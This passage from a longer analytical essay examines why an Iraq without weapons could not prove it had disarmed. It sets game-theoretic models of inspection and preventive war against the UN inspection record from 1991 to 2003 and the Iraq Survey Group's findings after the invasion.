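Monitoring also has an upper limit. The more inspectors see, the better their government could plan an attack, and beyond some point it would rather attack than keep the bargain. Suppose the bargain requires a 78% chance of detection, but any access that gives more than a 60% chance exposes too much. No amount of access is then both convincing and safe, so an innocent state will refuse inspections that would have cleared it. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach a bargain, even with imperfect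 monitoring.

In Iraq, the places that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for the government to open. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam Hussein lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and guarding Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior US officials nevertheless took Iraq's refusals of access as evidence that it had weapons to hide.

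Careful design can reduce the danger. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors enforcing a ban on intermediate-range missiles should be able to go almost anywhere at any time. It later decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. American negotiators then devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments came to consider the risk small enough and signed a treaty. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sees the same conflict between assurance and secrecy in monitoring AI chips.

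### The price of a confession

A state that has stopped cheating may be unable to prove it without admitting that it cheated. If it destroyed a hidden stockpile in secret, any record of the destruction also shows that it had hidden one.

A similar mechanism applies to confessions of past cheating, though Baliga and Sjöström did not model them. Inspectors can check evidence about weapons, but that evidence also changes what an accuser believes about a leader's character, which inspections cannot verify. The accuser may accept that the shells are gone but still conclude that a government that hid them once will do it again.

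Suppose that a confession brings relief worth R with probability r, and otherwise a punishment that costs P, while saying nothing leaves the state where it is. Confessing pays only if:

r × R > (1 − r) × P

If punishment would be three times as bad as relief would be good, the state has to be more than 75% sure of relief before it will confess. The accuser can promise leniency, but it has less reason to keep the promise once it has the confession. The state may then admit only what inspectors have already discovered, and each new admission shows that its previous declaration was false. Writers on Iraq call this the "cheater's dilemma".

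### How much suspicion is enough for war

An accuser does not need to be sure of a program, or even to think it likely, before attacking looks worthwhile. Suppose that an attack would cost a government C, while leaving a real program unchecked would cost it L. If the government thinks the probability of a program is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Attacking is cheaper when:

p > C / L

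If L is ten times C, the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example of five failed searches, suspicion fell to 3% if the searches were independent, so the government would not attack. If one trick might have defeated them all, suspicion stayed at 18%, and the government would attack a state it believed was probably innocent.

This calculation assumes that an attack would certainly end the program. If the chance were only 50%, the threshold would double to 20%, and an 18% suspicion would no longer justify war. The formula also leaves out the option of searching again, which normally costs much less than an invasion.

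A government that fears a program enough can make the threshold almost impossible to meet. US Vice President Dick Cheney is associated with the "one percent doctrine", under which the United States should treat an unlikely but catastrophic threat as certain. A threshold of 1% means that L is 100 times C. An accuser who started out 50% sure that the state had a program would leave it alone only if a search with at least a 99% chance of finding any program found nothing.

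A state with two enemies may be unable to keep both from attacking. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, models a country with one adversary inclined to attack if it is weak and another inclined to attack if it is arming. Suppose a neighbor attacks if it thinks the chance that the state has weapons is below 25%, and a great power attacks if it thinks the chance is above 10%. If they share the same information, no level of suspicion is safe. If the neighbor would instead attack only below 5%, the state is safe between 5% and 10%, so it has good reason not to clear itself completely.

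### Wars against states that are not arming

A state's decision to arm depends partly on whether it expects an attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyzed the decision to arm together with the decision to attack. The political scientist William Spaniel has set out the simplest version of this analysis, in which a suspect chooses whether to build weapons and an accuser chooses whether to attack without knowing what the suspect chose.

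If the suspect never built weapons, the accuser would have no reason to attack, so the suspect could then build safely. If the suspect always built them, the accuser would always attack, and the suspect would have wasted its money. In equilibrium, both sides must therefore act unpredictably. The suspect builds with probability C/L, which makes the accuser indifferent between attacking and waiting. The accuser attacks just often enough that the suspect gains nothing on average by building.

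If L is ten times C, the suspect builds 10% of the time. The accuser cannot see when the suspect is building, so nine out of ten of its attacks fall on a suspect that is not. Real governments have spies and satellites and should do better, but unless they can detect every attempt to arm, they may still attack innocent states. Debs and Monteiro call these wars "mistaken" rather than accidental, because the accuser chooses to fight and is wrong about its target. If the accuser had perfect information, its threat to attack would deter the suspect from building, and there would be no war.

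Debs and Monteiro argue that the invasion of Iraq was a mistaken war of this kind. After the September 11 attacks, US leaders feared an Iraqi nuclear weapon more and trusted their intelligence agencies less. They also expected to defeat Iraq at a fairly low cost. North Korea did have a nuclear weapons program, but attacking it would have cost far more because it could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Iraq's low C and high L in the threshold made it the likelier target, even though it had no program.

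Coe and Vaynman reject one claim in this account, that inspections could not have proved the negative. They argue that enough inspectors with permanent access to every possible site would have satisfied the United States, and point out that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the country at modest cost. However, the Survey Group worked under a military occupation, after the government had fallen. Its success shows what very wide access can establish, but a government that wants to stay in power may never grant that access.

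Spaniel objects that poor information cannot explain the war, because Iraq became much more cooperative once about 100,000 US troops had gathered in Kuwait. He argues that if uncertainty had been the problem, the United States would have returned to negotiations then. He adds that, besides gathering information, inspectors make a weapons program more expensive by closing off the easiest places to build weapons, so a smaller concession is enough to persuade a state not to start one.

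Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports remained ambiguous until the war began. They also argue that even if the United States had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no program, it might still have attacked for fear of failing to detect a later one. Such a fear makes the accused state's position much worse, because evidence about its present weapons can't prove what it will do in future. Only continuing inspections, or some other lasting restraint, could ease it.

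### Misperception

The political scientist David Lake thinks errors of judgment explain the Iraq war better than imperfect information and unreliable promises do. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, as Debs and Monteiro summarize it, he accepts that Iraq's inability to believably promise not to develop weapons was a fundamental cause. But he argues that such problems are always present in world politics, so they cannot explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. He blames bias and self-delusion on both sides. US leaders did not get the best available information about what the war would cost, and they ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programs. Saddam Hussein misjudged how determined the United States was, and sent mixed signals because he was addressing several audiences at once.

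Debs and Monteiro answer that these problems are always present but vary in severity. War becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the danger from a new weapon grows relative to the cost of preventing it. They consider Saddam's strategy risky but not irrational, because he hoped that France or Russia would oppose the invasion, or that casualties would turn the American public against it. They concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration saw an Iraqi bomb as such a great danger.

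Their answer deals well with North Korea but less well with bias, because C, L and p are a government's own estimates. Suppose a government expects a threat to cost ten times as much as a war, but has underestimated the cost of the war fivefold. It will attack at any suspicion above 10%, when the correct threshold is 50%. The attack follows from the government's beliefs, but if its suspicion was below 50%, a better estimate of the cost would have prevented the war. Lake's explanation is therefore compatible with theirs, and an innocent state may have to overcome both the uncertainty and the mistakes of its accuser.

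### Several motives for the same refusal

Models can show that an innocent state might have good reasons to turn inspectors away, but not which reason a particular government had. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if those inspections had not endangered the regime, and they reject the view that it resisted to deter Iran. Debs and Monteiro allow that Saddam may have wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his own population unsure about Iraq's weapons.

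The inspections a government refuses can hint at its motive. A government that is protecting other secrets should obstruct visits mainly at sensitive sites, while one that wants to preserve doubt should resist any inspection that might settle the question. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all of Iraq's obstruction involved sensitive sites such as the palaces and the Special Security Office. But a guilty government would probably hide its weapons at its best-guarded sites, so it might obstruct the same visits. Baliga and Sjöström warn that motives are especially hard to work out in countries without democratic institutions or a free press. Identifying the motive usually takes evidence from inside the government, such as records of its leaders' private conversations.

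## Iraq's accounts with the inspectors, 1991 to 2003

For twelve years Iraq and two UN inspection bodies argued over weapons that Iraq said it no longer had. The evidence consists of documents from those years: Iraq's declarations, the inspectors' reports, and governments' public statements. They show what each side knew and how it reasoned, but not whether the missing weapons existed, because the inspectors themselves did not know.

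### What the Security Council required

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and the related parts and factories. It then had to give them up for destruction under international supervision. The Council expected this to happen quickly, allowing 45 days to draw up a plan and, after approving it, another 45 for the first inspections and the handover.

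The Council also promised to lift its ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The ban would stay if members could not agree on this, and any permanent member could veto lifting it. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that her government opposed lifting sanctions automatically even after Iraq had disarmed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology by a US group that follows weapons treaties, this removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

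Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. A year later, in Resolution 1284, the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC and offered Iraq a smaller reward on easier terms. If Iraq cooperated fully for 120 days and made progress on its "key remaining disarmament tasks", the Council would suspend sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days. UNMOVIC had to make the requirements for each task "clearly defined and precise". UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) interprets this clause as protection for Iraq against inspectors who kept asking for more. But the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* pointed out that the Council had not settled what counted as a key task or as full cooperation. Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained from the vote on the resolution, and Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years.

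The Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programs. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further breach. Inspectors could enter any site immediately, including presidential palaces. They could also interview anyone in private and could choose to do so outside Iraq.

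All three resolutions required Iraq to account for its weapons and did not require the inspectors to show that it still had any. In February 2003 Blix said Iraq could comply either by handing over what remained or by presenting convincing evidence that nothing did. A government with nothing left could do only the second, and Iraq's own actions in the summer of 1991 had made that very difficult.

### What Iraq left out in 1991

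Iraq submitted its first declarations in April 1991. It admitted to having chemical weapons and long-range missiles, but denied having a biological weapons program. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies sets what Iraq declared beside what it kept back:

| Banned items | Declared | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
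| Special warheads, for chemical or biological agents | 30 | 45 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All of them |

According to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, UNSCOM later worked out that a committee including the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had decided to surrender only part of the arsenal, mainly the oldest part. The committee also meant to keep the documents and equipment that would let Iraq restart its programs.

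In June 1991 Iraqi officials blocked inspectors at two sites and removed banned equipment. Within weeks the government had decided to destroy much of the hidden stock itself. Its teams blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down other items. Iraq later told inspectors that it had wanted to get rid of things that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM". Inspectors were still trying to verify the destruction almost twelve years later.

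In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had kept these weapons and that it had destroyed them. It said then that it had not fully documented the destruction, but in a November 1997 letter to the Security Council it described the destruction as "entirely unrecorded", because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

The letter's account of what Iraq could have foreseen is hard to believe, because the Council had ordered supervised destruction only three months before. The letter is more plausible as a description of Iraq's thinking, since a record of the destruction would also have shown that Iraq had hidden the weapons.

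The word "entirely" was wrong, because some records had existed and inspectors had good reason to suspect that there were others. UNSCOM had an inventory of missiles that Iraq said it had destroyed. Inspectors also knew of two diaries covering the period in which Iraq said it had destroyed more than 500 tonnes of missile propellant. Iraq told UNMOVIC in January 2003 that it did not have the diaries.

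### Rebuilding the ledger

Without full records, inspectors had to work out from other evidence how much Iraq had acquired and destroyed. They did best with imported missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scud-B missiles, and UNSCOM was satisfied that it could account for 817 of them. UNMOVIC later questioned Iraq's claim that it had used 14 of the missiles as targets while developing a missile defense, because it doubted that Iraq would have used up valuable weapons that way.

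To account for warheads, inspectors dug up the destruction sites and counted the pieces. They found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads, half of them imported and half made in Iraq. This method depends on what an explosion leaves behind. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of its 1,550 R-400 aerial bombs, including 157 it had filled with biological agents, but about 500 were in too many pieces to count. Each bomb needed a parachute tail section, so UNSCOM tried to use records of the tail sections to work out the largest number of bombs Iraq could have made.

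UNSCOM had the same problem with missile engines and their parts. It could not make a full count because Iraq had used what UNMOVIC later called "thorough methods" of destruction. Destroying a weapon thoroughly ensures that it will never work again, but also leaves inspectors much less to identify.

Laboratories also tested weapon fragments to learn what the weapons had contained. They found traces of broken-down nerve agent, VX in particular, on pieces of warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with any chemical agent. Samples from other warheads suggested that at least seven had held anthrax, although Iraq had declared five.

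Inspectors sometimes used import records to expose a false account. Iraq said it had used certain foreign-made turbo-pumps, which feed fuel to a missile engine, in ground tests. UNSCOM obtained documents proving that two of them reached Iraq six months after the date of the tests. But this kind of check requires suppliers to cooperate. UNSCOM asked Iraq's main suppliers of rocket warheads and artillery shells what they had sold, and did not get the information. Those firms had also sold Iraq large quantities of similar munitions for ordinary use, which would have complicated the count even if they had helped.

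Aerial photographs were the most damaging evidence against Iraq's account. Iraq declared that 15 special warheads had arrived at Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that it destroyed them there the next day, and it produced a supporting document. A photograph of the site from 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also took inspectors to the spots at Bismayah where it said it had destroyed missile launchers that July. UNSCOM marked the spots with crosses and compared them with its photographs from that month, which again showed no activity. Iraq then changed the date it gave for the destruction to October 1991. Until August 1997, it had coached the people UNSCOM interviewed to support the July account.

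These discoveries proved that Iraq had given false dates and places, but not that it still had the weapons. The lie about the launchers seems to have concealed how long Iraq had kept them, rather than any it still had. The James Martin Center also notes that some of Iraq's other accounts turned out to be correct.

### What would not balance

By the late 1990s the largest gaps were in chemical weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry's summary of an UNSCOM report, UNSCOM could not account for 550 munitions filled with mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, or for about 16,000 unfilled munitions. Around 4,000 tons of the main precursors, the chemicals from which Iraq made its agents, were also unaccounted for. UNSCOM attributed the missing munitions mainly to Iraq's unilateral destruction of weapons.

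The 550 mustard shells were less than 1% of the 70,000 that Iraq said it had filled, and a wartime army could easily miscount by that much. Iraq first said that it had lost them shortly after the Gulf War, and argued that their contents would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen shells of the same kind, tested them in April 1998, and found that the mustard was still 94% to 97% pure. If the 550 shells existed, they were ready for use, so UNSCOM was right to take them seriously. In March 2003 an Iraqi commission said instead that the declared figures had always been approximations. That was also plausible, but nobody could check it quickly.

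A single document could greatly change the number of weapons unaccounted for. In July 1998 an inspector opened a safe at the Iraqi air force headquarters and found a tally of the bombs dropped during the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took the paper from her. When Iraq finally handed it over to UNMOVIC, Blix reported that it listed 13,000 chemical bombs dropped, while Iraq had declared 19,500. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, but Blix warned the Security Council not to mistake that figure for an existing stockpile.

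Iraq replied that the officer who compiled the tally in 1995 had left out three airbases, whose records had been destroyed when the bases were occupied in 1991. If so, Iraq had dropped the 6,500 bombs on Iran in the 1980s, and only the tally was incomplete. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation when the inspections ended. It also wanted Iraq to name the officer and say where he was.

UNMOVIC began with about 100 open questions like these and grouped them into 29 "clusters", from Scud missiles to genetic engineering. For each cluster, it set out what Iraq had said, what UNSCOM had found, what remained unresolved and what Iraq could do about it. It often began its list of remedies by asking Iraq to present any remaining weapons or provide evidence of their destruction. UNMOVIC conceded that, although it could usually describe a problem precisely, it often found it hard to specify everything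 that would solve it.

### The anthrax balance

Anthrax was the cluster in which UNMOVIC came closest to concluding that Iraq was still hiding something. Iraq grew the bacteria in fermenters (large heated tanks), using a nutrient medium that included yeast extract. To estimate how much anthrax Iraq could have made, inspectors could therefore use either the fermenters' capacity and running time or the amount of medium that was missing.

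Iraq declared that it had made 20 liters of anthrax in 1989 and 8,425 liters in 1990, all but the first 20 at a plant called Al Hakam. It said it had put some in bombs and missile warheads and poured away the remaining 3,400 liters or so at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. An annual report from the plant, which inspectors considered genuine, supported the figure for 1990. UNSCOM calculated that Iraq's equipment could have produced between 22,000 and 39,000 liters, and that the missing growth medium was enough for between 15,000 and 25,000. Nobody had evidence that Iraq had actually made that much.

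Inspectors did find evidence of some undeclared production. UNSCOM found traces of anthrax in two fermenters and a mobile tank at a vaccine factory in Daura, where Iraq said it had never made any. The annual report showed that the factory had not produced anthrax in 1990, and UNMOVIC concluded that production had probably taken place in the first two weeks of January 1991, just before the Gulf War began. A senior Iraqi scientist confirmed that the fermenters were running then, but could not say what was in them.

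Running at full capacity for those two weeks, the fermenters at Daura and Al Hakam could have made about 7,000 liters. UNMOVIC also had what it called credible information, from a source it did not name, that Iraq's total stock of biological agent had been 7,000 liters larger than declared. The two accounts then compare as follows:

| Liters of anthrax | Iraq's declaration | UNMOVIC's reconstruction |
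|---|---|---|
| Made in 1989 and 1990 | 8,445 | 8,445 |
| Made in January 1991 | 0 | About 7,000 |
| Left in bulk after filling weapons | About 3,400 | About 10,000 |
| Poured away at Al Hakam in 1991 | About 3,400 | Probably none |

Inspectors could not tell from the growth medium whether Iraq had made the 7,000 liters. Making that much would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen. But Iraq had imported some 43 tonnes of growth media of all kinds, and inspectors could balance the total only to within a few percent, a margin of error larger than the 140 kilograms in question. UNMOVIC decided that it was not worth pressing Iraq further about the yeast extract, since no answer was likely to make the figures more precise.

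The last line of the table depends on an argument about how sensible officials would have acted. UNMOVIC had information that Iraq moved its bulk anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. By July 1991 inspectors were in the country and Iraqi staff were cleaning Al Hakam to disguise its purpose. UNMOVIC reasoned that bringing the anthrax back there to destroy it would have been foolish, and inferred that the declared destruction had not happened. It stated a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters "was not destroyed and may still exist".

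Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion can still be weak because it requires all three to be true. Suppose it was 80% likely that Iraq made the extra anthrax, 80% likely, if so, that it moved the bulk stock, and 80% likely, if both were true, that it never destroyed what it had moved. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The third step is also the weakest. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the declared disposal site, so Iraq had evidently poured out some. Iraq could also have destroyed the rest at another place or a later date and lied about it, as it had lied about the launchers. UNMOVIC allowed that Iraq might have destroyed the anthrax later, and asked for proof if so.

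The balance also had little bearing on what Iraq could do next. UNMOVIC reported that Iraq still had the fermenters, bacteria and growth media to make anthrax, and that many of its trained staff now worked in civilian industry. UNMOVIC saw nothing that would prevent production on at least the scale of 1990. Two civilian facilities together held more than two tonnes of yeast extract, enough for about 100,000 liters at the rate UNMOVIC used. Iraq could have resumed production even if it had accounted for all 167 kilograms it had reported lost or stolen.

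### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

When UNMOVIC began work in Iraq on 27 November 2002, it had to establish what had happened to the old weapons and whether Iraq had done anything forbidden during almost four years without inspectors. Iraq declared that it had not, so UNMOVIC had no declared stockpile to count or admitted factory to visit. UNMOVIC wrote that it now had to "verify the absence" of new weapons and activities, and that the burden of supplying information was clearly on Iraq.

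By mid-February 2003, about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors had visited more than 300 sites without notice, including factories, universities, private houses and presidential palaces. They used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried structures and took more than 300 chemical and biological samples. They had screened three quarters of the samples, and the results agreed with Iraq's declarations. Governments had passed on many reports of underground weapons plants, but the inspectors found no such plants. UNMOVIC warned that they might have missed a hidden entrance.

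In January 2003, inspectors found 12 empty rocket warheads for chemical agents at a depot southwest of Baghdad, and a few more turned up later. One contained liquid, which proved to be dirty water. Iraq said it had overlooked the warheads since 1991. Blix thought this could be true, or that they could be "the tip of a submerged iceberg". UNMOVIC noted that Iraq did not seem to have a complete inventory of such warheads. This counted against Iraq's declaration, but also made it more believable that Iraq could not say where all its old munitions had gone.

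A more serious discovery was that an Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared as legal, had flown 183 kilometers in a test, 33 more than the limit. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy all its Al Samoud 2 missiles, and Iraq began on 1 March. It had destroyed 16 by the third day, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles*.

The inspectors had more trouble with rumored weapons than with real ones. Several governments told UNMOVIC that Iraq was making biological agents in sets of three large trucks. UNMOVIC could not question the people behind these reports, and Iraq had many thousands of trucks. UNMOVIC considered setting up movable checkpoints, with helicopters and drones to watch the roads around them. On 5 March Iraq denied having any such trucks and offered to assemble a range of refrigerated and other vehicles for inspection, but Iraq would have chosen which vehicles the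 inspectors saw.

Iraq could have given the inspectors better information about its personnel and imports. It named fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons program, while UNMOVIC's own files listed more than 325 at a single site. It failed to identify the supplier properly for almost 500 missile-related imports, often writing that foreign goods came from the "local market". Its declaration of December 2002 ran to some 12,000 pages, most of them reprinted. The declaration left out a table showing the import of 650 kilograms of growth medium, and someone had renumbered the pages, which led Blix to suspect that the omission was deliberate. Iraq had disclosed the same import in 1999 and acknowledged it again in February 2003.

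### Two readings of "unaccounted for"

On 14 February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. He added that many banned items were not accounted for, which he called a matter "of great significance". He said Iraq should hand these items over if they existed, or present credible evidence that they did not.

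The White House press secretary, Ari Fleischer, responded the same day to the news that Iraq had passed a law against weapons of mass destruction. According to the White House's *Denial and Deception* (2003), he called the law "12 years late and 26,000 liters of anthrax short", and 38,000 liters short of botulinum toxin, a lethal bacterial poison. He then described these as weapon systems that Iraq "possesses".

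His figures resemble UNSCOM's estimates of what Iraq could have produced. The anthrax figure falls within the range of 22,000 to 39,000 liters that UNSCOM derived from Iraq's equipment. The toxin figure is exactly twice the 19,000 liters Iraq had declared, and UNSCOM had said Iraq could have made at least double the declared amount. Three weeks later UNMOVIC put the anthrax at about 10,000 liters. It thought Iraq was unlikely to have made much more toxin than it declared, because too little growth medium was missing. It also thought any toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active.

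Fleischer also changed the meaning of something Blix had said. Blix was referring to the evidence that Iraq owed the inspectors when he said that "it is not the task of the inspectors to find it". Fleischer told reporters that, according to Blix, it was not the inspectors' task "to find the weapons". Fleischer's version implied that the weapons existed and Iraq was refusing to produce them, while Blix meant that Iraq had to explain a gap.

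The two men agreed that Iraq had to supply the proof but differed over what to conclude when it failed to. The White House treated the failure as a sign of possession, which makes sense only if an Iraq that had destroyed its weapons could have proved it. Blix left the question open. His organization was not always so careful, since the "strong presumption" about anthrax in its March document is fairly close to the White House's view. UNSCOM had also written in 1999 that Iraq's "inability" to settle the main issues would point to "more ominous explanations" for the rest. That inference would be fair if Iraq had refused to settle them, but it is much weaker if Iraq was unable to.

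### Reasons to disbelieve Iraq

Iraq had earned much of this suspicion. For four years it told inspectors that it had no offensive biological weapons program and that its Al Hakam plant was civilian. After the Gulf War the plant made what Iraq called a biological pesticide. UNSCOM analyzed the product and found that its bacterial strain could not kill insects. It then found Iraqi documents showing that officials had known this.

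By 1995 UNSCOM had gathered so much evidence that on 1 July Iraq admitted to producing biological agents on a large scale, though it still denied putting them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then led inspectors to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at his chicken farm and admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with the agents. UNSCOM had relied on Iraq's word for favorable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council, so it had to revise them.

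Between 1991 and 1993 Iraq also worked on a missile that it hid from UNSCOM, relabeling the engine drawings as helicopter parts. At the sites where Iraq had unilaterally destroyed weapons, officials planted pieces of destroyed weapons, moved others and took some away, even after Iraq had admitted to the destruction in 1992. Once inspectors knew officials had arranged the fragments at some sites, fragments at any site became weaker evidence that Iraq had told the truth.

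Iraq also repeatedly denied the existence of documents that it later produced or that inspectors later found. By 2003, its statement that there were no more documents was very weak evidence, even if it had become true. An accuser who followed the record closely could reasonably think that Iraq was very likely still concealing something.

Iraq's long history of lying about weapons did not prove that it still had them, and a panel of experts appointed by the UN had concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk" of its banned programs was gone. The record up to March 2003 was consistent both with a government that was still hiding weapons and with one that had destroyed them but had hidden and lied about so much else that it could no longer prove it. Only the searches and interviews that followed the invasion could show which was true.

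### Iraq's late offers

In February 2003 Iraq began to offer the inspectors more. At talks in Baghdad on 8 and 9 February, its officials proposed testing the ground where they said they had poured out anthrax and the ingredients of VX, to calculate how much they had disposed of there. Blix told the Council that his experts were "not very hopeful". UNSCOM's tests had already shown that anthrax had been there. New tests could show the same, but after almost twelve years they were unlikely to show whether Iraq had poured out 3,400 liters or 10,000.

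Blix saw more promise in a list of 83 people who Iraq said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Inspectors could question them separately and compare their stories. But most of the people UNMOVIC asked to see refused to talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. By mid-February only three had agreed to UNMOVIC's terms, though Blix called those interviews informative. A South African delegation was also in Baghdad to explain how its government had won the world's trust after giving up nuclear weapons.

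Iraq then offered to hand over metal fragments of missile engines, which it had refused to give UNSCOM because it objected to having them analysed abroad. Inspectors took new samples from R-400 bombs that had been dug up at Al Aziziyah. On 3 March Iraq proposed that the two sides jointly excavate the sites where it had destroyed its missile warheads and count the remains again, and it named eight people who had done the work. UNMOVIC could not yet tell whether any of this would help. An earlier count had failed, and nobody could be sure that the remains had been left undisturbed.

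UNMOVIC wrote that where gaps in Iraq's account could not be satisfactorily explained, long-term monitoring might "provide compensation and confidence". Such monitoring would have addressed what Iraq could still make, which by then mattered more than what had happened to old yeast extract. But it would have taken years, and the United States was already speaking of weeks on the day Iraq made its first proposals.

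In 1999 the Council promised Iraq a precise list of tasks. Blix presented a draft of the list on 19 March 2003, the day after his inspectors left Iraq. The war began the same day, and the Council took no decision on the list.

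## What Iraqi documents and interviews showed after the invasion

When US-led forces took Baghdad in April 2003, they gained control of Iraq's weapons sites, government files and many of its senior officials. Investigators could then check what UN inspectors had only been able to infer, and they concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. They had more difficulty working out why the government had behaved as if it had them, and they never found some of the missing weapons.

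### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

In September 2002 the Pentagon brought together former UNSCOM inspectors to advise on hunting for Iraq's weapons. Duelfer recalls in *Finding the Truth* that the inspectors recommended an investigation that drew on help from Iraqis. War planners instead created a unit that followed the invading troops from one suspected site to the next, and it found no weapons.

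In May 2003 the Defense Department and the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group, which worked until September 2004 and had about 1,600 people, including support staff and contractors. Duelfer, who took over in January 2004, compares the task to a homicide investigation combined with a doctoral dissertation.

The group began with the sites that prewar intelligence had linked to banned weapons, from a list of more than 500. Looters had reached many of them first. Iraqis also reported hidden weapons, but almost none of their reports proved accurate, and many were attempts to collect a reward. Coalition troops had seized thousands of boxes of government papers, which hundreds of linguists, mostly in Qatar, summarized for a database. Some of the papers that looked most important were forgeries, and Duelfer never learned where they came from.

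Interviews were the best source on what Iraq's leaders had intended and what had become of the weapons programs. The Iraq Survey Group questioned hundreds of Iraqis, including several who had run weapons work. After US troops captured Saddam in December 2003, one FBI agent talked with him for several hours a day over several months.

All these people had reasons to shape their accounts. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, talked at length but never about anything that implicated him in a crime. Technicians who had been willing to help began avoiding the group after US officials said publicly that they might face trial. Saddam wanted to influence how history would remember him, and knew that his lieutenants would otherwise tell the story in their own favor.

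Investigators compared Saddam Hussein's account with those of other detainees. This can expose one person's lie, but not a false account that they all had reason to give. The finding that Iraq had no stockpile did not depend on trusting the detainees, because 16 months of searching had not turned one up either. The findings about motives had much less physical evidence to support them.

### Old shells and future plans

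In April 2003 Iraq had no "militarily significant stocks" of chemical or biological agents, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2010). The Iraq Survey Group found no equipment set up to make chemical agents, though it judged that Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Iraq still had banned missiles, but it had declared them. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) records that Iraq had destroyed 72 of its 97 Al Samoud 2 missiles by the time the inspectors left.

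Between 2004 and 2011, US forces also recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions, all from the 1980s. UNMOVIC's history helps explain how Iraq could have lost track of so many. Iraq filled about 130,000 chemical munitions and, by its own account, used more than 101,000 in combat. Ordinary army units handled them alongside conventional shells and moved often, and some chemical shells had conventional markings, so Iraq itself had trouble telling them apart. A state can therefore leave weapons out of its declaration by mistake.

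Duelfer also concluded that Saddam meant to restart the programs once sanctions ended. Oil ministry records showed that escaping sanctions was Saddam's highest priority, and that he was rebuilding the state weapons complex as money came in. Senior officials were convinced the programs would resume. Nobody found a written plan, but Duelfer thought analysts should not expect one or treat its absence as evidence that no plan existed, because Saddam often left no record of sensitive decisions.

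If Saddam would have written nothing down whether or not he planned to rebuild his weapons programs, the lack of a written plan is not evidence either way. But the conclusion that he intended to rebuild then rests on spending that could also have served ordinary weapons, and on the expectations of men who had survived by guessing what he wanted. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, summarizes Duelfer's report as finding that Saddam may have had rebuilding in mind but had no organized effort or strategy to do it.

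### Which gaps closed

UNMOVIC and the Iraq Survey Group went back over several of the gaps that were open when the war began:

| Open in early 2003 | What investigators learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 liters of anthrax | Iraqi scientists described the destruction of anthrax near a palace in 1991 | Probably destroyed, amount unconfirmed |
| 157 bombs filled with biological agents | Inspectors verified the remains of 128 | 29 missing, but no longer dangerous |
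| About 550 mustard shells | Former officials contradicted one another | Open |
| Trucks for making biological agents | A key informant admitted lying | Closed |

UNMOVIC had been partly right about the anthrax. Iraq claimed to have poured away its bulk stock at the Al Hakam plant. In March 2003, UNMOVIC presumed that Iraq had not done so and that the stock might still exist. By 2006, UNMOVIC thought that Iraq had apparently destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991. Iraqi scientists told the Iraq Survey Group that some of the destruction took place near the presidential palace at Radwaniyah, in Baghdad. If they were telling the truth, Iraq's account of the disposal was incomplete, but the anthrax was gone. Scientists who had destroyed anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces might well have been afraid to admit it to their own government, let alone to the UN.

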